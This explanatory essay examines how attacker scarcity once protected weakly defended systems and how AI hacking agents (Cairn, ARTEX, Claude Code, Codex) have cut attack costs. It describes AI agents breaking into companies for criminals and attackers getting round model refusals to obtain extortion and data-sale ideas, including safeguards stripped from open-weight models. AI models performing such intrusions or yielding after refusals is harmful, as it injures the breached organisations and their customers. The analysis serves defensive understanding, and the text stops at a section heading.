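# Security practices that relied on attackers being scarce and unskilled

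## How the cost of an attack decides who gets attacked

Defenders of computer systems have never had the time or money to protect everything equally well. They have left much of it weakly protected, including the networks of small firms, old code that nobody has read for years, programs with a few hundred users, and industrial equipment that runs on obscure protocols. This often worked because few people had the skill to break in, and those people had limited time and mostly chose targets they could make money from. Several common security practices depend on this shortage of attackers, which may not last now that AI systems can do part of an attacker's work. To judge which practices are at risk, we need to understand how the shortage protected people. The best explanation is economic, and researchers worked out most of it between 2010 and 2014.

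A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are separate jobs, and each takes skill and time. The software's maker fixes a flaw by issuing a patch, a correction that users then have to install. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the maker knows of it or has a fix, so the maker has had zero days to respond. An n-day is a public flaw that has a patch, where n is the number of days since the flaw became public. Attackers can keep using an n-day against anyone who has not installed the patch.

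### One attacker, two billion defenders

Textbooks traditionally start with one defender, Alice, and one attacker, Mallory, who tries a list of possible attacks in turn until one succeeds or the list runs out. Alice is safe if and only if she blocks every attack on the list. One popular textbook accordingly has the principle that defenders should assume an intruder will use any way in he can find.

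In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley applied this rule to two billion Alices, roughly the number of people then online, and argued that they cannot each have a Mallory. Even if there were two million cyber-criminals, about a third the number of software developers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one. A rule that is right for someone facing a determined attacker therefore cannot be right for everybody. As further evidence against the rule, Herley points out that most people ignore most security advice and come to no regular harm.

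The rule also gives poor guidance. If one gap is as bad as a hundred, closing ninety-nine of them gains nothing, and nobody can say which to close first. Herley expects the reply that no one takes the rule so literally, and the same textbook does go on to say that protection should match the value of the thing protected. He answers that this weakens the rule without putting anything definite in its place. Everyone neglects something, and they still have no basis for choosing what.

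### The profit condition

For attackers who want money, Herley's grounds are simple: an attack has to pay. Write C for the cost of an attack and E{G} for the average gain over all attempts, failures included. The attacker stays in business only if

E{G} − C > 0.

C includes the cost of finding people worth attacking and of turning whatever the attacker gets into money, as well as the cost of the break-in itself. The textbook rule is the special case where the gain is infinite or the cost is zero, because then nothing deters the attacker.

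Herley thinks it is a mistake to treat the cost of cyber-crime as near zero, as people often do. His reasons matter now because much of the worry about AI is that C, the cost of an attack, is falling fast. If an attack cost nothing, criminals would aim it at everyone all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is. There is no obvious reason why a script that finds dozens of victims today would find dozens more every day after. Independent attackers also compete for the same victims, which lowers the return for all of them. The abstract of a Herley lecture on TV Worldwide lists this as a separate constraint.

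Costs can grow in two quite different ways as an attacker adds targets. In a scalable attack the total cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets, so going from N targets to 2N adds very little:

C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N).

Phishing, the mass mailing of fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords, is the standard example of a scalable attack. Once a criminal has set up the machinery, sending ten million emails costs barely more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, which reports on a talk by Herley. Viruses and worms work the same way. In a non-scalable attack, someone has to work on each target, so the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets, C(N) ∝ N. One example is looking up where a person went to school in order to answer the security question on their account.

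Herley counts scalable attacks as a minority of attack types, since any attack that can't be fully automated is excluded. They are also conspicuous. When a campaign reaches millions of people, defenders notice it and rival criminals copy it.

An attacker who works target by target can reach only a few people, so each victim must be worth far more than the average. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) notes that fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, because a few very rich people pull the average up. The targeted attacker does best to ignore nearly everyone else. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is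 worth.

Herley concludes from this that everyone has to guard against scalable attacks, because those reach everyone, and that defenders should look for threats to neglect among the attacks that need labour for each target. Many of the practices now in doubt because of AI follow this advice, whether or not the people who adopted them had read Herley. The advice depends on that labour staying expensive.

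### Finding a target worth attacking

A target is viable if an attacker can break in and make more money from it than the attack cost. The richest people in the world are easy to identify, but attacking them is not reliably profitable. Viability also depends on things the attacker can't see beforehand, such as whether the bank will reverse the transfer.

One way round the problem is to attack everybody. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, works out when that pays. Let d be the fraction of the population that is viable, G the net gain from a viable target, and C the loss on each attempt that comes to nothing. The average return per person attacked is d·G − (1 − d)·C, and this is positive only if

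d > C / (G + C).

To break even when 1% of targets are viable, an attacker must gain at least 99 times the cost of an attempt from each success, and 9,999 times if only one in 10,000 is viable. At the lower rate, if each attempt takes $1,000 of skilled labour (an invented figure), each success must bring in about $10 million. If the labour costs only $10, the required gain falls to about $100,000, a sum that ordinary firms can lose.

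The other way is to choose, and here the arithmetic is harsher than most people would guess. Say that one target in 10,000 is viable and that the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay. Herley writes T for the success rate the attacker needs. The attacker must then find some visible sign, a job title or a postcode perhaps, that is commoner among viable targets than among the rest by a factor of

T / d = (1/20) / (1/10,000) = 500.

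For example, a population of a million people might contain 100 viable targets. If the sign picks out all 100, the attacker can make at most 1,900 mistakes, since 100 successes in 2,000 attacks is the one in 20 he needs. The sign can therefore wrongly flag no more than 0.19% of the 999,900 people who are not viable, which means it must flag viable targets at least 526 times as often as everyone else. (Herley's formula drops some small terms and gives 500.) By comparison, Herley cites mammograms, which flag women with cancer about 14.5 times as often as women without it, and appendicitis diagnosis, where the ratio is about 7.8. Medicine reached those figures after decades of work on very large numbers of known cases. The attacker has no such records, and would have to find victims before he could learn how to recognize them.

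As viable targets get rarer, the number of successful attacks falls even faster. Herley's 2012 paper considers an attacker who scores potential targets fairly well, ranking a viable target above a non-viable one 90% of the time. If attacking the top-scoring 1% of the population would lose money, this attacker does best to attack only about 5% of the viable targets. If attacking even the top 0.1% would lose money, the share is about 0.2%. Nearly all the people who could have been robbed at a profit escape, because the attacker can't tell who they are.

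One illustration in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* overstates how much an attacker's chance of success falls when viable targets are rarer. Herley says that signs which give a 90% chance of success when one target in 100 is viable give only a 0.09% chance when one in 100,000 is. He got the second figure by using an approximation at a probability too high for it to be accurate, and the full formula gives about 0.9%. That is still a hundredfold drop, so his argument holds.

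This explains why Nigerian scammers tell an absurd story about a prince's fortune. Sending the email is nearly free, but every reply starts weeks of correspondence. The story puts off everyone except the most credulous, so the scammer spends his time on people likely to pay. Defenders can make viable targets harder to identify, and Herley suggests phantom bank accounts that look promising but only waste an attacker's effort.

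### Turning access into money

Getting into a bank account is often easier than getting money out of it. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, looked at stolen passwords for American bank accounts and concluded that the supply of passwords was not what limited thieves. US rules limit a customer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50, and most banks refund the full loss. If a password were enough to move money out irreversibly and without trace, any customer could send her own savings to a second account, report a theft and collect the refund. Banks would not survive offering such terms, so, they argue, transfers that need only a password must be reversible.

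Thieves therefore use money mules, people who accept a reversible transfer and forward the money by an irreversible one, often believing they have been hired to work from home. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief moves $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule's. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the fraud is discovered, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, so the mule is the one who loses the $8,100 that the thief gained. Most mules can be used for only one transfer, and one industry report that Florêncio and Herley cite put the ratio of stolen credentials to available mules as high as 10,000 to 1. Underground sellers offered the passwords to accounts holding $10 million for $500, a price nobody would accept if they knew how to empty the accounts themselves.

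This argument is persuasive about bank passwords, and Florêncio and Herley claim no more than that; they set aside email accounts and barely discuss losses by businesses. It no longer describes cyber-crime in general well. In 2014 Herley listed ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, as one more possible strategy that worked best on people without good backups. He thought the total amount of money to be made was small, and cited a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam and earned its owners $2.7 million. Since then, and well before AI played any part, extortion paid in cryptocurrency has weakened one of the limits Herley described by letting criminals collect without a mule. It works on almost any organisation that needs its data or wants to keep them private.

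### What each neglected defence leaned on

A more recent equation puts the pieces in a form that suits software flaws. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, write the value of an attack to a criminal as

value = (profit per exploit) × (number affected) − (cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit).

The last term is a one-off cost. Labour spent on each victim is counted in the first term, because it reduces the profit. The equation explains why criminals concentrated on popular software even though its makers defend it best. An exploit for a program with 10 million users costs more than one for a program with 10,000, but not a thousand times as much.

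A fall in the cost of an exploit can be enough to make a program worth attacking. Suppose an attacker makes $1 from each affected user. An exploit that costs $500,000 and reaches 10 million users earns him a $9.5 million profit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users might cost only $20,000, but he would still lose $10,000. If that exploit cost $2,000 instead, he would make $8,000, even though the program's users and code hadn't changed.

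According to Carlini and colleagues, criminals used to have to choose between putting great effort into one rich target, such as a bank, and running a crude attack on millions of people. Doing both took more human labour than anyone could pay for, which is why ransomware encrypts everything instead of looking for the one document its owner would pay most to keep private. They argue that language models let criminals do both.

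Each practice that relied on scarce or unskilled attackers leaned mainly on one part of this equation.

| What defenders did | Term they leaned on | Why it seemed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Defended small organisations and ordinary people lightly | Profit per exploit | An expert's time cost more than the victim would yield |
| Patched only the flaws they expected attackers to use | Cost of building the exploit | Few people could build exploits, so most flaws never got one |
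| Relied on obscure protocols and closed designs | Cost of finding the flaw | An attacker had to learn the system first |
| Left old code unaudited | Cost of finding the flaw | Reading it was slow, dull work |
| Ignored software with few users | Number affected | Too few victims to repay the effort |
| Kept a known flaw secret until a fix was ready | Cost of finding the flaw | A second finder seemed unlikely to turn up soon |
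| Counted on protections that make an attack tedious | Cost of the exploit, and labour per target | The attacker would give up or go elsewhere |

Five of the seven practices rely on the high cost of finding flaws and building exploits. The other two depend on that cost more than they appear to. A program with few users is safe only while an exploit costs more than an attacker could gain from those users, and a small firm is safe only while an attacker would have to pay someone to do the work of attacking it.

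### Attacker scarcity and the Uber passwords

Some targets escape even though attacking them would be profitable, because there are too few skilled attackers to reach them all. *Offense at Scale*, a paper by Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack, calls this attacker scarcity. It defines the term as the assumption that sophisticated attacks need rare expertise and a lot of time, which limits how many targets face serious pressure at once. Its example is a software company with 50 employees, which runs little risk of an expert intrusion, whatever the quality of its defences, because the people capable of one have more valuable targets. Large enterprises benefit too, because so few groups can keep up an attack on a well-defended network that a security team can plan for a limited number of serious attempts.

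A 2016 break-in at the ride-hailing company Uber illustrates the shortage. Two men in their early twenties, Brandon Glover and Vasile Mereacre, took passwords that had leaked in earlier breaches and tried them on GitHub, a site where developers store code. Uber's former head of investigations, Mat Henley, described this at a trial covered in Courthouse News' *Former Uber security chief details hunt for hackers behind 2016 data breach*. Some Uber staff had reused their leaked passwords on GitHub. The pair found a key to Uber's cloud storage there and used it to reach the records of 57 million people. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin to delete the data and keep quiet, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy*.

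Mereacre testified that the pair weren't after any one company, Courthouse News reported. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes how they chose Uber. A script had checked the leaked passwords and returned more than 100,000 that worked. They listed the organisations these passwords opened, added each one's rank in a table of website popularity, and sorted the list, which put Uber at the top. In Herley's terms, a scalable method had given them an enormous supply of access, and popularity was their visible sign of a viable target. Each company then took labour, because they had to search through code, get the data out and haggle for weeks over a price. When they tried the same thing on LinkedIn, over data from its subsidiary Lynda.com, they wrote that they expected a big payment because "this was hard work for us".

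Adrian Sanabria, who advises companies on security, estimates that 99.997% of the working passwords went unused. That precision is doubtful, because the count of 100,000 rests on his account alone and he credits the pair with only one victim besides Uber. An interviewer whom Uber sent to question Mereacre reported that they had also got into StubHub, Angie's List and others. But a few more victims would hardly change the proportion. Many of the passwords presumably led to nothing of value. Others must have given access to companies that would have paid something, and those companies escaped because two people can run only so many extortions between October and January. Sanabria compares this with a 2026 case in which criminals with almost no skill had an AI tool do the whole job, at about $50 per successful break-in.

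### Attackers who do not need a profit

Herley says his model covers only attackers who want money. Carlini and colleagues make the same restriction and list some of the attackers it leaves out. The creator of the Morris worm, an early program that spread by itself across the internet, acted mostly out of curiosity. In 1996 intruders rewrote the US Justice Department's website to read "Department of Injustice". Others attack to knock a service offline, steal trade secrets or disable an enemy's infrastructure. These attackers have often achieved their goal once they are in, so the difficulty of turning access into money does not protect their targets. A water utility may be a good target for a saboteur even if no criminal could profit from it.

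*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that past incidents are a poor guide to the rare and much worse attacks by people who don't care about cost, because most recorded attacks come from criminals. It distinguishes criminals, who spread their effort over soft targets, from states, which hardly care about cost, and disruptors, who want only damage. Cost keeps criminals away from the hardened systems that many financial firms share, but it does little to deter states. A defender who neglects an attack because it is unprofitable also has to consider who might carry it out at a loss.

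Spies and saboteurs still faced one of the same limits, because they needed skilled people and even a government with unlimited money has a finite number of those. Activists and vandals needed them more. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) that the need for skill also filtered attackers by character. He thinks murderous doctors are rare partly because the long training that teaches doctors how to poison someone also instils a code of ethics. Hacking lost some of that filter decades ago, when "script kiddies", who understood little about computers, began running attack tools written by others. But they could attack only what those tools covered. A vandal with a grudge against a town's waterworks had to learn its equipment or find someone who knew it, unless a ready-made tool fitted.

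## How far AI has increased the number and skill of attackers

In NCSC-NL's *AI is accelerating and amplifying threats*, seven Dutch public bodies, including the police and both intelligence services, warn that AI will increase the number, scale and complexity of cyber-attacks. Warnings like this combine three changes that can happen separately. There may be more attackers, because people who couldn't hack before now can. Each attacker may launch more attacks, because software does work they used to do themselves. And each attack may be more skilled, and so get past defences that would have stopped the same attacker a few years ago.

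Who is most at risk depends on which of these is happening. A small firm that escaped attack because experts had richer targets is in danger from the first two, even if attacks become no more sophisticated. Users of an obscure industrial protocol were protected because few attackers understood it, so they have more to fear from a rise in skill.

### Putting the changes into numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, keep the changes apart. They model nine kinds of attack, and in each the expected yearly harm depends on four things: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. They call the combined effect of AI on the first two the volume uplift:

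volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × attackers, with AI) / (attempts per attacker × attackers, without AI).

If AI doubled the number of attackers and each made three times as many attempts, the volume uplift would be 6. The efficacy uplift is the probability that an attempt succeeds with AI divided by the probability that it succeeds without AI. If AI also raised the probability of success from 5% to 10%, the efficacy uplift would be 2, and there would be 12 times as many successful attacks.

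The nine scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues estimated how each factor would change if AI could solve given tasks from two collections of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They made estimates for the best AI of October 2025 and for an imagined AI that could reliably solve every task in both collections. In both cases, the estimated increase in volume was largest for amateur phishing and for data breaches by attackers one level above amateurs. For ransomware, the estimated number of attackers rose for small firms but hardly changed for large ones.

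In the model, the most capable spies make fewer attacks with the AI of 2025 than without it. One reason given is that AI tools would mislead experts or get in their way. Murray and colleagues suspect that part of the fall comes from their method, because the estimates with AI covered a narrower range than those without it. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if nobody expects fewer attacks.

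Language models simulating experts produced most of these estimates. Nine human experts also gave estimates, but for only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. There, the models' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%, and the humans expected a far larger rise in total risk. If the human experts are right, the models' estimates of these quantities are probably too low in the other scenarios as well. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

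Their definitions are more useful than their estimates, but the ratio can't measure uplift for attacks that don't yet happen. They give the example of script kiddies attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody does this today, the denominator is zero. This limitation matters a great deal here because many weakly defended systems are close to this case, since their owners counted on almost nobody attacking them. Past incidents can't show how fast such attacks will grow.

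### More attacks from each attacker

The best evidence from real attacks concerns the second change, and much of it comes from a free program called Cairn. Cairn directs AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. An operator enters a target and a goal. The agents post each fact they discover to a shared board, where the operator can also post hints. They then decide what to try next, and continue until they reach the goal or have nothing left to try. Security firms use such programs for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break in and report the weaknesses. Criminals use them too, and some left the web page that controls their copy open to anyone who found it.

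*Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes a search by the security company NorForge that found more than 20 open control panels, probably run by criminals. Fourteen seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking group, which had set up over 1,100 attack projects across them. Its targets were mostly in the United States, Japan and Australia, and it apparently wanted lasting access to online shops and their payment systems so that it could make money from them later.

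There were too many projects for anyone to have typed them all in with much care, and the group seems to have automated that job as well. One typical task, written in Chinese, covered shopping sites in four countries with traffic of between 200,000 and 1.5 million. According to the task, browser-control software had already checked that each site accepted orders. Herley's targeted attacker struggled to find visible signs of a worthwhile target. For a thief who wants card numbers, a working checkout on a busy site is such a sign, and software can look for it on thousands of sites.

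*AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports* (Cross, 2026) reports that the attacker spent roughly $5,000 to breach more than 100 company websites, or about $50 per site. *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports more than 1,200 attempts at around $5 each, which implies that more than nine in ten failed. These figures are rough because both articles are short news items about NorForge's research.

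Under Herley's profit condition, an attack that fails 90% of the time can still be profitable. At $4.17 per attempt and one success in 12, the attacker breaks even if each success brings in $50. If each attempt took $1,000 of skilled labour, the figure invented earlier for illustration, each success would have to bring in $12,000. Most small web shops are safe from the second attacker because they are worth less than $12,000 to him, but far fewer are worth less than $50.

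Time matters as much as money. Cross reports an average of just under 23 hours per intrusion, so a hundred intrusions would take almost 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The agents did that work, and they could do it on many targets at once. The 2016 Uber hackers had to spend weeks of their own effort on each company. Cairn removes much of this limit on attackers' time, at least for the break-in.

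Other attackers have succeeded more often than one time in 12. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, covers another campaign run with Cairn. According to Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, the attackers gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations. The comparison is loose, since 19 is a minimum and taking some data may be easier than gaining lasting control of a web shop. However, a defence company is presumably harder to break into than a shop. An operator with 19 targets also has time to read the board and post hints, which may explain some of the difference.

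YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) describes a test of a similar program, ARTEX, by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. The agency told ARTEX to deface two targets it had set up on isolated machines. One was a server running a two-month-old release of GitLab, which organisations use to store source code. That release had publicly known flaws, and ARTEX took over the server in about 35 minutes for roughly €2. The other was a training site full of deliberate flaws, which ARTEX defaced in about a minute for less than €0.20.

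The test was small, with one release of the tool, one AI model and two targets, and no defender was watching either target. ARTEX also had trouble identifying which version of GitLab it was facing, and the 35 minutes are counted from when the version was known. The €2 covers only the charge for using the AI model, but it is close to the roughly $4 per attempt in the Cairn campaign, which is some reason to believe both figures.

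An attacker may pay more or less than either sum, since servers and the operator's time would add to it and theft would reduce it. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributes the low cost of these attacks partly to illegal resellers of access to AI models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a political hacker who ran his campaign on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid service and charge it to an account.

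### More people who can attack

Hacking used to require an understanding of computers. In 1998, seven members of the hacking group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier, who gives this example on Schneier on Security, thinks the claim was partly bravado, but nobody without their knowledge could have made it. He argues that for most of history, skill (knowing how to do something) was the same as ability (being able to get it done). Ready-made tools began to change that by letting script kiddies carry out attacks without that skill, and AI is speeding up the change.

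The Cairn operators fit this description well. They could break into a hundred companies, yet they hadn't put a password on their own control panels. One task on an open panel contained the credentials for full control of the server where they kept their stolen data.

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the security research group OALABS, describes one such attacker in detail. He had installed two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on a machine he had broken into. Both are commercial products for programmers, and Claude Code did most of the work. Because the agents ran on that machine, their complete records stayed there. OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions, which included the attacker's instructions, the tools the agents used, the models' written reasoning and every occasion on which a safeguard stopped them. The researchers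 had Claude build a program to help them read the records because there were so many.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man whose instructions to Claude were often vague and showed little skill. Claude filled in the gaps by researching which services a company had exposed to the internet, picking out possible flaws, writing the exploit code and checking that it worked. In the recorded sessions, he broke into at least 14 companies. Because the researchers could see exactly what he contributed, the case is strong evidence that a person with little skill can now do what used to require a competent hacker. But it covers only one man and can't show how many others there are.

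Nobody has a count of attackers. The closest figures count copies of a tool, exposed consoles and known criminal groups. The Chinese engineer who wrote ARTEX withdrew its code in October 2026, three months after publishing it. By then people had copied it more than 12,000 times, according to a Canadian government figure that YAC News cites. Many of those people must have been researchers or merely curious. Techzine's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that in early November the FBI counted over 1,600 ARTEX consoles that anyone could reach over the internet. That count leaves out hidden consoles and may include those of honest testers. One group can also run several consoles, as the 14 Cairn panels show. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three criminal groups are known to be using Cairn, which is a small number for so many attacks.

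Britain's agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and its Dutch counterpart says attackers use such tools in most current incidents. Both statements would be true even if the same criminals had switched to better software. ARTEX only appeared in July, so the number of attacks using it started from zero. A rise in attacks of every kind, or many suspects with no history of hacking, would be better evidence of new attackers. For now, the case that AI has brought in new attackers rests on what newcomers can now do, on individual examples such as the OALABS attacker, and on the tools being free.

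An increase in unskilled attackers endangers companies that scarcity had protected, whose easily exploited weaknesses nobody had ever tried. An anonymous commenter under Schneier's essay argued that the number of unskilled attackers makes no difference, because a defence either keeps all of them out or can be breached by all of them. This argument has some merit for companies that were already being attacked, since people running the same program tend to find the same weaknesses. But AI agents don't take the same route every time, so a tenth attempt may succeed where nine have failed.

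Skilled criminals have also started using AI. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study by security researchers at the network company Cisco, draws on AI chat logs that criminals accidentally left exposed. Some of the criminals used AI to write code, and in some cases it produced very sophisticated malicious code. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that hackers of every skill level appear in the logs, and that they mostly used closed models, which companies run on their own computers with safeguards against misuse. The hackers easily bypassed those safeguards.

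All this evidence is biased towards careless attackers. NorForge found people who forgot to set a password, OALABS found one who left his records on someone else's machine, and Talos found people who exposed their chats. Careful attackers are missing from all three, so the share of careless ones among AI-assisted attackers is surely lower than it looks. Snorre saw no obvious sign of state hackers on the open panels, but he assumes they know how to secure a dashboard and so wouldn't appear there.

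### How much more skilled the attacks are

Officials are calmer about the third change. According to Martin, the British agency says that none of the weaknesses it has seen AI tools exploit are new, and that the tools give a typical attacker no capability he couldn't already have had. It thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of these attacks. *5 vragen over de opkomst van ai en cyberaanvallen* (van der Beek, 2026) reports that Daniel Kapellmann Zafra of Google's threat intelligence group made a similar case at a conference in The Hague. He thinks AI speeds up existing techniques and has produced no "supermalware".

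AI tools may use the same old techniques, but they make it dangerous to rely on nobody looking for a weakness. The British agency also says that the tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and learn immediately from their failures. Techzine reports that Mandiant, a security firm, watched ARTEX carry out 27 actions in 23 seconds while checking what a victim's cloud account would let it do. A human attacker might know all of those actions but never bother to try most of them. The British agency gives the examples of a forgotten key and an unprotected interface, which could once have gone unnoticed for years but which a tool can now find in minutes.

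At least one case doesn't fit the claim that nothing is new. An intruder broke into DIVD, a Dutch volunteer group that warns organisations about flaws, using two previously unknown flaws in its helpdesk software. Investigators concluded that he was probably using ARTEX. The British statement describes what that agency had seen by November 2026, which doesn't establish a limit on what the tools can do.

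But the attacks are noisier than a skilled human's would be. An agent that tries everything leaves many traces, so a defender who is watching can detect it easily. The Dutch agency also saw this in real incidents, where the tools took creative routes around some defences and then fell back on crude steps that filled the victim's logs. The agency judges that existing security measures remain effective, and results in real attacks are mixed. Noise does little to protect an organisation where nobody reads the logs, and the British agency warns that later tools may be quieter.

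AI also helps skilled attackers, perhaps more than the 2025 models allowed for. In September 2025 a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Techzine reports that a year later Microsoft named six groups that used ARTEX. Five were Chinese or North Korean state hackers, and the sixth was a gang in Cambodia that was after money. On several occasions, one of the state groups gained privileged access to a victim's cloud systems within three hours. These groups could already hack, so their choice of a free public tool suggests that it saved them work.

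Anthropic similarly says in its 2026 report that a political hacker, a state spy and several individuals seeking money each kept up attacks on many victims that would have needed several skilled operators only a year earlier. Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, so it can't say how common such attackers are. But its investigators have concluded from these cases that they can no longer infer much about who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it is. Defenders have long made the reverse inference, predicting how sophisticated attacks would be from who was likely to attack. A company that thought no sophisticated attacker had reason to target it would leave out the defences needed only against such attackers.

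### Models without safeguards

Companies that run closed models can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and shut accounts. These controls don't work on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can run the model on their own hardware and remove its safeguards, or rent a copy from which someone else has already removed them. The Dutch test used a version of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, with its safeguards removed.

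Open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. For general ability, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public closed ones. These measurements don't support Schneier's claim in July 2026 that small, cheap open models, especially several working together, are just as good as the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

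Schneier's larger point still holds after the correction. The half-year lag gives defenders time to prepare for what the best public models can do today. After that, the ability is in circulation and no company can withdraw it. The lag already doesn't matter for many targets, because a model far weaker than the best available can break into an outdated server. ARTEX can run on closed or open models, and Techzine argues that well-designed tools around a weaker model can make up for its limitations.

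Safeguards can also hinder defenders. During an internal test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the commercial models refused to help, so it ran an earlier version of GLM on its own machines. Criminals were using closed models in most of the conversations that Talos collected. That may partly be because Talos was looking for the records that cloud-based tools leave behind, but it also suggests that many criminals haven't yet found the safeguards troublesome enough to switch to open models.

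### The work that remains

A break-in is only one part of a crime for money, and this gives the best reason to doubt that a hundredfold fall in its cost will mean a hundred times as many victims. Suppose that breaking in takes a share f of the labour a criminal spends on each victim, and that AI makes that part s times faster. The number of victims he can handle then rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

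If AI speeds up only the break-in, the rest of the attack still takes as long as before, including negotiating a ransom and recruiting people to move the money. The remaining work limits the overall gain, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If breaking in was half the work, an AI that did it instantly would only double an attacker's capacity. If it was 90% of the work, capacity could increase at most tenfold. Florêncio and Herley found this pattern in bank fraud long before AI, when thieves had far more stolen passwords than money mules.

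The OALABS records support the argument up to a point. After each break-in, Claude wrote a report estimating the stolen data's value in dollars, according to Help Net Security. Claude and Codex refused most often when the attacker wanted help turning the data into money, and they often recognised that no honest penetration tester would ask for this. The attacker eventually got a list of suggestions anyway, including extortion, selling the data or the access, and stealing funds directly. Although he broke in successfully 14 times, nothing in the records confirms that he made any money. He may have been paid somewhere that the agents couldn't see.

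The big Cairn campaign may have been at the same stage. Its operators were collecting access to payment systems for later use, so the $50 is the cost of gaining access once, and nobody knows how often that access made money. If it did only one time in ten, each success would have to bring in $500 to break even. A thief could hope to get well over that from a shop with hundreds of thousands of visitors.

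Murray and colleagues found something similar in their risk models, where the number of attempts per attacker was never the factor that changed a scenario's risk most. Language models made the estimates, and the reasons generated with them were that an attacker who does more runs a greater risk of arrest and may lack the servers and other equipment to keep it up. These reasons are sensible, but they are a 2025 model's guesses, and one group has since run more than 1,100 projects from 14 panels, which suggests it has enough equipment.

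The limit is also weaker for some crimes than for others. Agents in the Cairn campaign planted tools that would let their operators return and skim payment cards, which means copying customers' card numbers as they pay. Skimming needs no negotiation with the victim, although someone still has to turn the card numbers into cash. A hacker can instead sell the access to another criminal, but the buyer has the same trouble finding time for the remaining work. If AI can search stolen files for blackmail material, as Carlini and colleagues expect, it will also do part of the work that follows a break-in.

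The limit applies to what criminals earn, not to what victims lose. The 14 companies had an intruder in their systems whether or not he was ever paid. In Herley's model, an attacker who keeps losing money gives up. That must be true eventually, but it takes much longer when each loss is $50 than when it is months of an expert's work. The argument has little force for political hackers and saboteurs, who aren't after money.

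## Lightly defending small organisations and ordinary people

Security advisers usually tell organisations to protect things in proportion to their value. A bank pays people to watch its network day and night, while a village dentist only installs updates and makes backups. The advice makes sense because protection shouldn't cost more than the loss it prevents. If a break-in would cost the dentist $50,000 and she can expect one every 50 years, she loses $1,000 a year on average, so a monitoring service at $10,000 a year would be a waste of money.

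The value of the dentist's records determines how much she can lose, but how often she loses it depends on who attacks her and how skilled they are. Proportional protection therefore makes sense only if skilled attackers leave low-value targets alone, an assumption people rarely state. If a skilled attacker broke in every two years, she would lose $25,000 a year on average, and the monitoring service would probably pay for itself even though nothing in her surgery had become more valuable.

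Light defences were enough for small organisations and ordinary people because skilled attackers chose the most profitable victims. A specialist who needs 12 working days for each successful break-in can manage about 20 a year, so he will pick the 20 most profitable. A dentist is safe from him even if robbing her would make a small profit, because he would have to give up a richer victim to do it.

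AI agents make each attack take less work, and they remove much of the attacker's need to choose between targets. Someone running dozens of agents can attack a dentist and a richer victim on the same night.

### The break-even sum

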